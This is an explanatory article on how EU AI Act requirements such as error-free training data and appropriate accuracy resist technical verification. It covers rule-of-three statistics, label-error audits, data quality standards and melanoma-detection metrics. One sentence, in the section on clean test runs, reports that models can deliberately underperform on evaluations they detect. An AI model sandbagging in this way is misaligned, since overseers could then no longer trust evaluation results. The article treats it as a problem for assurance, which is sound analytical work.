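# Legal requirements for AI systems that cannot be technically verified, and what is used in their place

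## What it takes to confirm that an AI system meets a legal requirement

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Article 10 requires that the data behind certain AI systems be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Other articles require an appropriate level of accuracy and effective human oversight. Laws in the United States and China make similar demands, such as that hiring tools not discriminate or that chatbot output be truthful. Nobody can currently test for these properties the way an engineer tests whether a cable carries its rated load.

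Suppose a company trained a program to sort job applications, using several hundred thousand old applications labelled by whether a recruiter thought the applicant suitable. Article 74 gives an inspector from a national authority full access to the training, validation and testing data. She can find some errors with a short script, such as a birth year of 1880 or two copies of the same form. But she can't find out whether a man rejected in 2017 was really unsuitable, because he never got the job. She could pay other recruiters to label a sample again, but that would only give her a second set of opinions. Even if she could establish that 2% of the labels were wrong, Article 10 doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

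Verifying a property means establishing by test, measurement or proof, to a stated level of confidence, that a system has it. A report that testers found no failures therefore counts as verification only if it also states how hard they looked and how high a failure rate they could have missed. The Act's own term, conformity assessment, is looser. Article 3 defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the requirements, but sets no standard for what counts as a demonstration.

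### Five reasons why a property may resist verification

It can be hard to confirm that an AI system has a property the law requires, for five reasons. The law may not define the property. There may be no ground truth to compare the system with. Failures may be too rare, or possible inputs too many, for testing to confirm the property. The property may be one of people rather than of the system. Finally, it may be impossible, even in principle, to determine the property from the finished system. Many hard cases combine two or three of these problems, and the remedy depends on which ones are present.

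Missing definitions are the easiest to see. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or case law that clarifies what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. A pass-or-fail test needs a number, so whoever writes the test has to choose one. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into 43 automatic checks for AI software and declares each such choice, with the grounds for it, so that an auditor can dispute it. But the developer still chooses the number. Measurement can begin once a legislator or standards body decides on a figure.

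Ground truth means the correct answers against which data or outputs are compared. For a system that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the answers become known over time, at least for the people who got a loan. For a system that grades essays, the only answers available are the marks of human examiners, who disagree with one another. Ground truth is even harder to establish for free text. Paul and Nandy point out that generated text has no fixed target, so bias in it takes the form of tone, hedging or attitude to risk, none of which has a right value. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) reports a view from the literature that compliance with the Act will be difficult or even impossible to measure while researchers lack agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias. A regulator can decree a reference answer, such as the majority vote of a panel of experts, but the test then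 measures agreement with the panel.

A property can have a clear definition and clear right answers and still be impossible to confirm because there are too many cases to test. A language model accepts more inputs than anyone could try, so testing can find inputs that cause errors but cannot show that none remain. An attacker needs only one that works. Around the time the Act was adopted, Bill Marino, then a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, listed its technical difficulties and pointed to adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model err. Researchers had studied them for a decade without finding a dependable defence.

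Whether human oversight is effective depends on how the supervisor performs under a real workload. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with concrete checks and sorts the checks into tests, which observe how a system behaves, and controls, which look at procedures, safeguards and documents. It lists red teaming, in which people attack the system on purpose, as a test of resistance to attack. All seven of its checks for human oversight and autonomy are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over or that the system keeps logs. It is easy to confirm that a stop button exists, but harder to confirm that the operator will notice a wrong output and press it. Marino cites research on cognitive biases that suggests people supervise AI poorly. An experiment could measure how often real operators catch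 errors, but the result would hold only for those operators under that workload.

Some requirements concern how a system was made, and the finished system may hold no trace of that. Training turns data into millions or billions of numerical weights, and two different data sets can in principle produce the same weights. When they do, inspecting the weights cannot reveal which data set the developer used, and only records of the training can. Marino describes a related problem for the many providers who build on models that they can reach only through another company's interface, or whose training data they have never seen. These providers cannot check what the supplier tells them, but this obstacle is practical and access would remove it. He also mentions work on cryptographic proofs that would let a supplier demonstrate a model's accuracy without handing over the model.

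### What a run of clean tests shows

For rare failures, elementary statistics gives the limit exactly. Suppose a system fails on any single test with probability p. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The value to look for is the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

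Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent tests show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would show at least one failure in more than 95% of such sets of n tests. The rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug-safety specialists use it to bound the rate of side effects that no trial participant suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is free of the effect.

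*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. For a service that receives a million such requests a year, that result is compatible with about 5,700 failures. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many.

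Kaur finds such tests useful for common failures. To put a failure rate below 1%, 299 tests without a failure are enough, and for failures that common, passing all of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The tests are less useful for harms that are rare and grave. If the question is whether a harm occurs at a given rate or at half that rate, and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure shift the odds between the two by less than a factor of two. For harms rarer than this, Kaur advises the field to stop calling for larger benchmarks and to require another kind of evidence.

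All this rests on two assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that the tests are independent. Testing 520 rewordings of one request is closer to running one test than 520. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined evaluation reports in which AI developers gave zero or near-zero results, and found counts that do not fit the formula. A figure from OpenAI was based on repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a report on Google's Gemini the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. If a developer reports 0% without giving the number of tests, nobody can calculate a bound.

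The other assumption is that the test cases are drawn from the conditions of use. Developers often have a stock of test cases already, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that these often do not follow the distribution the system will meet in operation, and labelling enough new ones usually takes a great deal of time. If a program for reading chest X-rays passes 3,000 tests on images from one hospital, the results may not hold at another. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random. Models can also deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, which Kaur treats as a real problem.

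### What takes the place of verification

Legislators seldom drop a demand because nobody can verify it. They, and the regulators and developers after them, settle for something else that they can check or accept. Six such substitutes recur:

- A qualifier turns an absolute demand into a matter of degree: data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible".
- A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for the property the law names: Paul and Nandy replace bias in a chatbot's answers with eight measurable features of the text, which they compare while changing nothing but the customer's demographic group.
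- A process obligation is a duty to carry out and document certain steps, whatever the system then does: a provider must examine its training data for possible biases.
- Disclosure gives outsiders information in place of proof: the developer of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of the content it trained the model on.
- A presumption lets one fact count as another: a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows the contrary.
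- Enforcement after harm relies on evidence from actual use: an authority fines a provider or orders a recall once an incident has exposed the fault.

These substitutes are all legitimate, but each has a drawback. A developer can examine its data for bias, document the examination carefully and still sell a biased system. A fine after the fact requires somebody to have noticed the harm, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns what the software did.

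Proxy metrics need the most care because they look the most like verification. Paul and Nandy tried their 43 checks on two business systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator. The checks reproduced every finding of a manual audit by experts and cut the labour by roughly 75%. That is a useful saving, but the checks can be no stronger evidence of fairness or robustness than the manual audit was. The experts who did that audit faced the same undefined terms and lack of ground truth.

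### Who does the checking under the EU AI Act

How much depends on a substitute for technical verification varies with who applies it, and in the EU that is mostly the developer. The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices and sets its strictest requirements short of a ban for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and covers AI that is a product regulated under those laws or a safety component of one. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a bank buys credit-scoring software, the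 software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43 requires the provider to assess itself through "internal control", with no outside body involved. Providers of biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the recognised standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications. Otherwise they must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such work. AI in regulated products goes through the procedure set by the relevant product law. Third-party assessment also centres on paperwork. Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, though it can also call for further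 tests.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy describe a hypothetical case that they think would escape this requirement. A company updates the documents that its chatbot searches, and the rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%, but no new assessment follows because the model itself has not changed. A lawyer might reply that Article 3 defines a substantial modification to include unplanned changes that affect compliance. To apply that definition, someone would have to measure the error rate again and know what rate is too high.

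Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities supervise it. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The authorities can demand documentation and data sets. They can get the source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to assess conformity and when checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which amends the Act, also allows the AI Office to enter business premises, copy records and order access to an AI system. Paul and Nandy put the maximum fine for breaches of the high-risk obligations at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Even with all these powers, the inspector of the job-application program would not know whether the man from 2017 was unsuitable.

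The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The regulation known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its recitals cite delayed standards and guidance and the late establishment of national authorities as reasons. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one of the standards. Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

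Vera Lúcia Raposo, who holds that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment has only postponed the problem. She is right about the requirement for error-free data, which the amended Article 10 keeps.

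## Error-free training data (EU AI Act, Article 10)

The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in April 2021, required training, validation and testing data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without qualification. The adopted Article 10(3) is softer. The data need only be "sufficiently representative", and they must be complete and error-free only "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose".

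Critics had attacked the absolute wording early on. Liza's 2022 workshop paper, *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes Fiazza as saying that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill". Fiazza thought the problem especially difficult in medical robotics, where the data would have to account for rare events, unusual anatomy and rare diseases. According to Liza, Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, in *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, also thought the rule impossible to enforce in practice and feared that it would hamper innovation. Liza objected that the Commission had not defined its terms closely enough for anyone to design a compliance test.

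In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring instead that data sets be "appropriately vetted for errors", according to the law firm Baker Botts. An inspector could look for records of the vetting. The adopted text went back to requiring error-free data, but only as far as possible. This is harder to check, because an inspector would have to find out how many errors remain and how many of those the provider could have removed.

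The Act does not define what counts as possible. Three experts could recheck every label in a set of a million, but Article 10 does not specify whether the cost of doing so matters. One clue is in Recital 67, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, states that the requirement should not affect the use of privacy-preserving techniques. Some of these techniques deliberately add random noise to the data, so the legislators evidently accept certain errors when there is a good reason for them.

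Even specialists sometimes overlook the qualifier. The European Commission's non-binding online summary of Article 10 describes the required data as "free of errors" without qualification. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a paper on practitioners' difficulties with data quality rules, includes a table that presents Article 10(3) as an absolute requirement and attributes the softer wording only to the recital.

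### What counts as an error

Some errors are matters of fact. If a file gives an applicant's birth year as 1979 instead of 1997, a birth certificate would prove the mistake. But Recital 67 extends the requirement to labels, and most labels record somebody's judgement. If two out of three recruiters call an applicant suitable, the developer will probably store "suitable", and no document can show whether the third recruiter made a mistake.

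Correctness also depends on what the data are for. A hospital's billing code can accurately record what the insurer paid for but poorly record what the patient had, so the same code can be correct for forecasting costs and may be an error for training a diagnostic program. The words "in view of the intended purpose" account for this, and they also mean that no one can certify a data set as error-free for every purpose.

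It is also unclear what would count as an "error" when a model learns from raw text or images with no human labels, a problem Liza pointed out before chatbots made it familiar. A web page may falsely claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, yet the training data can contain an accurate copy of that page. A model meant to learn how people write may need the page, while the developer of a model meant to answer questions about astronomy might prefer to drop it.

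Article 10(3) also requires data to be representative, which can be judged only by someone who knows the population the data should represent. A bank can compare its data with the ages and incomes of its present customers, but a company that sells recruitment software to employers across Europe does not know who will apply for their jobs next year.

Liza argues that nobody can assess completeness without knowing how much data is enough. That would take a theory of how well a model will do on cases it has not seen, and she found none that gave usable guarantees for deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most current AI. Her argument holds if the goal is an exact figure, but developers can get a rough answer by training once on half the data and once on all of it. If the second model is hardly better, more data of the same kind would probably add little. This comparison cannot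 detect kinds of cases that are missing from the whole dataset.

### Errors in widely used data sets

In 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller, audited the test sets of ten widely used image, text and sound data sets for label errors. They had a model predict the label of each item without having trained on it, and flagged the items for which it confidently predicted a different label. They then showed each flagged item to five paid online workers, using only a sample of the flagged items for the largest data sets. On average, the workers did not confirm the original label for 51% of the flagged items.

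The average error rate across the audited datasets was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. In ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, it was about 6%. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the items that the model had not flagged. The audit also showed that software can't do this work alone, since about half of the items the model flagged contained no error.

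Newer tests have similar faults. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in a popular exam-style test for language models contain an error, based on experts' rechecking of 5,700 of them. Among the virology questions they checked, the figure was 57%. Also in 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists and reviewed by other specialists.

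All these audits covered test data, to which Article 10 also applies. Error rates in training data may well be higher, because training sets are far larger and developers usually check them less carefully. Northcutt and his co-authors found that a smaller model can outperform a larger one when the labels are corrected and the mislabelled items make up a somewhat larger share of the test. In that case, a developer who relied on the original labels would have chosen the worse model.

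### What a random sample can reveal

Suppose a provider has a million labelled records. A checker examines 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and finds 12 errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 1.2%, but a different thousand would have given a somewhat different count. The upper end of the 95% range is the error rate p at which a sample this good, with 12 errors or fewer, would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

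Σ (from k = 0 to 12) C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k) = 0.025

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k records out of 1,000. Solving for p gives about 2.1%. The lower end, about 0.6%, is the rate at which 12 or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time. The full set therefore contains between 6,000 and 21,000 bad records.

If the checker had found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 bad records in the million. To bring that limit below 100, she would need to check about 30,000 records and find no errors. The size of the full set hardly affects the calculation as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a provider with a billion records can estimate its error rate from the same size of sample as one with a million. Halving the width of the estimated range takes roughly four times as many records.

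The calculation so far assumes that the checker finds every error. If she finds only 80% of them, the 12 she found suggest a true count of 15. A provider can estimate the share she misses by having a second checker review the same sample. If the second checker finds 10 errors, and the first had found 8 of those, then the first seems to catch about 80% of errors, and dividing 12 by 0.8 again gives 15.

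That calculation works only if the two checkers miss things independently. If a tumour is too small to see on a chest X-ray, both radiologists will miss it and agree on the wrong label. Only a biopsy or the patient's later history would expose the mistake. Recruiters who share a prejudice can also agree on wrong labels, as can labellers and checkers who work from the same faulty instructions. There is even less reason to expect independence when a language model both writes and checks the labels.

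An overall error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose that applicants over 60 make up 2% of the records, so about 20 of them are in the sample. If 6 of the 12 errors concern these 20 people, their group's error rate is 30%, while the overall rate is still 1.2%. Even if all 20 records were correct, the error rate for the whole group could be as high as 14%. Sampling small groups more heavily addresses this, but it requires knowing in advance which groups matter. No sample of the records can include people who are missing from the data altogether.

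Random sampling is still the best evidence a provider can offer about errors that a careful person can recognise. Article 10 does not require it, and a European provider chooses its own sample size and checkers. China's rules for chatbots set sampling quotas for training data.

### Records, formulas and an unfinished standard

Article 10 does prescribe data governance. Under paragraph 2, the provider's practices must cover, among other things, where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and which gaps could prevent compliance. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For the job-application program, it would have to state that "suitable" means a recruiter once judged the applicant suitable. This is useful because an inspector can then ask whether that judgment is a sensible thing to teach a machine. But,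 as with any process obligation, a provider can keep good records and still have bad labels.

*Recital 67*, as reproduced by Holistic AI, allows providers to use third parties that offer certified compliance services, including verification of "data set integrity". Such a firm may help because it has less reason than the provider to be lenient, but it also lacks the correct answers needed to check the data for errors.

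Measurement standards replace "free of errors" with quantities that can be calculated. The main international one is ISO/IEC 5259-2, published in November 2024. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it without changes in May 2025 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The standard covers 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. A European standard brings a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

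A table in *Big data quality framework* gives simple, typical formulas for measuring data quality. Completeness is the share of values that are not missing. Consistency is the share of values that satisfy set constraints, such as that nobody starts a job before being born. A computer can calculate both in seconds. Accuracy is the share of values that are correct, and to calculate it, somebody must already know which ones are correct.

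One workaround is to measure syntactic accuracy, which concerns only whether a value has a permitted form. The birth year 1979 passes even if the applicant was born in 1997. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) classifies the measures in ISO/IEC 5259 and an older standard, ISO/IEC 25024, by whether software can calculate them alone or needs outside input such as parameters or domain knowledge. A provider that reports only the automatic measures can truthfully list many good scores without having checked whether any label is correct.

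ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, defined 18 such measures in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) and applied them to sensor readings from aircraft engines and to a US census data set that researchers have long used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. It assessed accuracy for the engine data but not for the census data, where it assessed label quality, completeness and several other characteristics. The omission is understandable, since confirming what those people earned would require their tax records.

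The census results also show that a poor quality score does not necessarily mean the data contains errors. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that about 31% of the men in the data were high earners, compared with about 11% of the women. ETSI's method treats this gap as a warning sign of bias, but it may accurately reflect an unequal labour market. ETSI also counted it as a failure of data quality that age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals. The usual remedy is to blur or delete such details, which makes the data less exact and less complete. Improving one score can therefore lower another, and Article 10 gives no rule for weighing them against each other.

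The draft European standard prEN 18284 is meant to settle these matters for the AI Act. According to its published scope, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will provide metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The drafts are confidential, but James Davenport, who convened the working group, outlined the June 2025 version in a talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The drafters had seen that labels need their own treatment and gave annotations a whole chapter, separate from the one on raw data.

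Progress on the standards has been slow. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC committed to having the key AI Act standards available by the end of 2026 and called for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that prEN 18284 was due to go to the Commission by 15 June, before the public had commented on it. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the draft as under development.

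Even a finished standard may not contain a maximum error rate. In JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's research centre says it expects criteria for choosing data quality metrics and rules on the evidence a provider needs to justify its choice. It also warns that a document with only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, so prEN 18284 will need firm requirements. Those are hard to write. According to Davenport's slides, his group left out another paragraph of Article 10, on the use of sensitive personal data, partly because it did not know how to standardise "strictly necessary". "To the best extent possible" looks no easier. If the standard lets providers set their own threshold, following it will still create a legal presumption that their data are good enough.

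Article 42(1) creates a presumption that does not depend on a standard. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting in which people will use the system, it is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which requires data sets to take account of that setting. The provider gains little from this, because it must still show most of what Article 10(4) would have required it to prove. The presumption covers only paragraph 4, so it does not excuse errors under paragraph 3. Records from a hospital in Lyon, for example, reflect that hospital's setting very well, but they also include any errors its doctors habitually make.

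### Training data that the provider has never seen

A small company might further train another firm's large language model on 20,000 job applications of its own. It can check a sample of those applications for errors, but not the vast body of text used to train the original model, which the supplier may regard as a trade secret.

It is unclear whether Article 10 covers that text. Paragraph 1 requires providers to develop high-risk systems using data sets that meet the criteria "whenever such data sets are used". On a broad reading, this includes the supplier's data because the finished system depends on them, and hardly any company in this position could then demonstrate compliance. A narrow reading includes only the 20,000 applications. A company that writes instructions for the model without training it could also invoke paragraph 6, which applies the criteria only to testing data when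 development involves no training. An opponent would answer that the model was still trained, even if another company did it. The JRC expects the coming standards to apply to high-risk systems built on general-purpose models, but notes that the Commission's request to the standards bodies does not cover the duties of those models' own developers.

Article 53 partly fills this gap by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Under Annex XII, this documentation covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated them. A company can learn from it that its supplier filtered web pages for quality, but not how many errors got through. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk.

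The company can also test the finished system on data that it has checked itself. This is probably its best option, because the system's output is what matters to a job applicant. Such a test will catch an inherited error only if one of the test cases covers it. The test cases must also be new to the model, since a model can do well on questions that were in its training data. Davenport's outline includes such a requirement, the "semantic independence of testing data", but a company that cannot see the training data cannot be sure that its test meets it.

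## An appropriate level of accuracy (EU AI Act, Article 15)

Article 15 gives providers a reason to test the finished system, which they can do even if they cannot vouch for its training data. Paragraph 1, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness, the ability to cope with faults and disturbances, raises separate problems. The Act does not set a minimum level of accuracy.

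In machine learning, accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in early 2022 that the draft Act relied on accuracy metrics, because a cancer test can score well on accuracy while missing many cancers. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission has since told the standards bodies to read accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". Statistical accuracy is only one of several ways to measure that capability.

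This reading answers ICCL's objection, but it leaves the provider to decide how to measure the capability and how much of it is enough. According to *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the level of accuracy should suit the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission's decision describes the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. So the maker of a program that checks moles could compare it with products that hospitals already consider good. But the maker of the first product of its kind has nothing to compare it with, and a poor product might pass if all the existing ones are poor.

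*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, by Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, divides the assessment of accuracy into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what minimum performance to require. These are statistical choices, but they also depend on which errors people are willing to accept. The paper's running example is a program that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

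### Which errors a metric counts

Suppose that 0.2% of the population has melanoma, or 200 people in 100,000. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right about the other 99,800, so its accuracy is 99.8%. A program that examines the photographs, finds 90% of the melanomas and clears 90% of the healthy people detects 180 of the 200 cases but raises 9,980 false alarms, so its accuracy is only 90%.

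| Measure | Definition | Always "no" | Examines the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | 99.8% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of melanomas that the program finds | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people whom it clears | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | Share of its alarms that are real | No alarms | 1.8% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of the people it clears who are healthy | 99.8% | 99.98% |

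The first program has higher accuracy and specificity than the second, but nobody would buy it. The second has a precision of 1.8%, so about 55 out of every 56 people it flags are healthy.

To choose between them, somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Say that a missed melanoma is U times as bad as a false alarm. The program that always answers "no" then does 200U of harm, and the other does 20U for its misses plus 9,980 for its false alarms. The second program is better if

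20U + 9,980 < 200U

which is true when U is above about 55. Most people would probably say that missing a melanoma is worse than 55 unnecessary appointments. A health service with too few dermatologists might hesitate, since 9,980 extra appointments would delay the treatment of other patients. Plain accuracy sets U at 1. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* adds that using any such number assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service belong on one scale, which is itself an ethical position that some would reject.

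The paper takes the 99.8% figure from a news story about a skin cancer app, apparently DERM, a tool from the British firm Skin Analytics. Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* gives 99.8% as DERM's negative predictive value in a review covering more than 33,500 patients, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person.

A test can have a high negative predictive value simply because few of the patients tested have the disease. The research collaboration NIHR ARC KSS reports that only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in England lead to a confirmed case. Skin Analytics, which develops DERM, reports in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* that 1,889 of 9,742 skin cancers, or about a fifth, were melanomas. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 1.2% of referred patients have melanoma.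 A program that always answered "no" would then have a negative predictive value for melanoma of about 98.8%, just one percentage point below DERM's. DERM is far more useful than that program, but the difference shows in its sensitivity, which Skin Analytics puts at 97% for melanoma.

### Turning several metrics into one

Developers often merge metrics into a single score. A common one is the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R. A parameter β sets how much recall counts:

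F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Suppose program A has a precision of 50% and a recall of 60%, while program B has a precision of 20% and a recall of 90%. With β = 1, A has an F-score of 0.55 and B has 0.33. With β = 2, which textbooks usually describe as making recall twice as important, A still leads by 0.58 to 0.53. With β = 3, B leads by 0.67 to 0.59. A reader who sees only an F-score of 0.67 cannot tell that B misses one melanoma in ten, or that four out of five of its alarms are false.

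A weighted sum of precision and recall would be easier to interpret, and reporting the two separately is easier still. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* favours separate reporting because it lets outsiders see the consequences. The provider must still make a value judgement about how low each metric may fall, and it can be stricter about one than the other.

### Who is in the test set

A test set that mirrored the general population would contain very few melanomas, about 20 among 10,000 people. If the program found 18 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The developer can add photographs of melanomas until the interval is narrow enough. But precision depends on how common the disease is, so precision measured on the enriched set will be much too high, and the developer has to recalculate it for the real population.

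The people in the test set should also resemble the patients. Developers usually try to achieve this by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each part of the data. As characteristics are added, there are soon too few people to fill every combination. Two sexes, four age bands, six skin types and two diagnoses make 96 combinations, and many of those for melanoma would contain no patients. If a developer balances sex and skin type separately, the test set may still have hardly any dark-skinned women, and errors that mainly affect them would go unnoticed. The choice of characteristics to balance therefore determines which groups are protected from unnoticed errors.

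The measured accuracy also depends on how the developer divides the data. If photographs of the same patient end up in both the training data and the test set, the test is easier than it would be with new patients. Dividing the data by patient avoids this, but makes it harder to balance characteristics of the photographs, such as the camera used, across the two sets. Bootstrapping, which draws many new test sets from the original one, shows how much the score varies by chance.

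### Where to set the bar

An obvious standard is the accuracy of people who do the same job. But people differ in accuracy, so the provider of a program that does a dermatologist's job, for example, has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best. The right comparison also depends on the program's role. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* considers a hospital where high-risk patients see a dermatologist every year. It argues that a program replacing those visits should do better than the dermatologist, but that a lower level may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a family doctor. If nobody did the job before, there is no human accuracy to compare with.

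The provider must also decide whether only the best estimate has to be above the bar, or the whole 95% confidence interval. If the program finds 18 out of 20 melanomas, its best estimate of 90% passes a bar of 85%, but the program fails if the whole interval has to be above the bar.

Skin Analytics lists a target of 95% sensitivity for melanoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. The difference is sensible, but setting these targets means deciding how many people with each disease a program may miss. DERM exceeded the melanoma target, with 97% sensitivity, and still missed about 57 of the 1,889 cases.

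Britain, where the AI Act does not apply, has postponed part of the decision. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, conditionally recommended DERM for use in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). UKAuthority's *AI powered skin cancer detection tool approved for conditional NHS use* reports that the rollout will take three years while researchers collect more evidence on effectiveness and safety. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, provided that someone stops the rollout if the evidence is unfavourable.

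### Why a good test score may not last

Even a provider that makes all four choices well has measured performance only on its test data, and actual patients may differ from those in the data. Suppose a clinic tests the 90% sensitive, 90% specific program on referred patients, 6% of whom have the disease. Out of 100,000 patients, it would detect 5,400 cases and raise 9,400 false alarms, for a precision of 36%. If the company sells the program to the general public as a phone app, precision drops to 1.8%. Sensitivity may fall as well, since cancers in moles that never worried a doctor are more often early and hard to recognise.

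Skin colour is another difference. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested several leading skin programs on 656 new images. The programs did substantially worse than in their original tests, particularly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Further training on the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin. One purpose of DERM's conditional period is to gather more data on patients with darker skin, according to Rated Doctor's *NICE Approves AI Tool to Triage Skin Cancer*.

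Conditions also change after the test, as when a hospital buys new cameras or a recession changes which borrowers fail to repay. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 data sets from fields such as healthcare, transport and finance, and found that performance deteriorated with time in 91% of cases. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a long period and then failed abruptly. A provider can slow the decline by retraining, but then has to test the new system.

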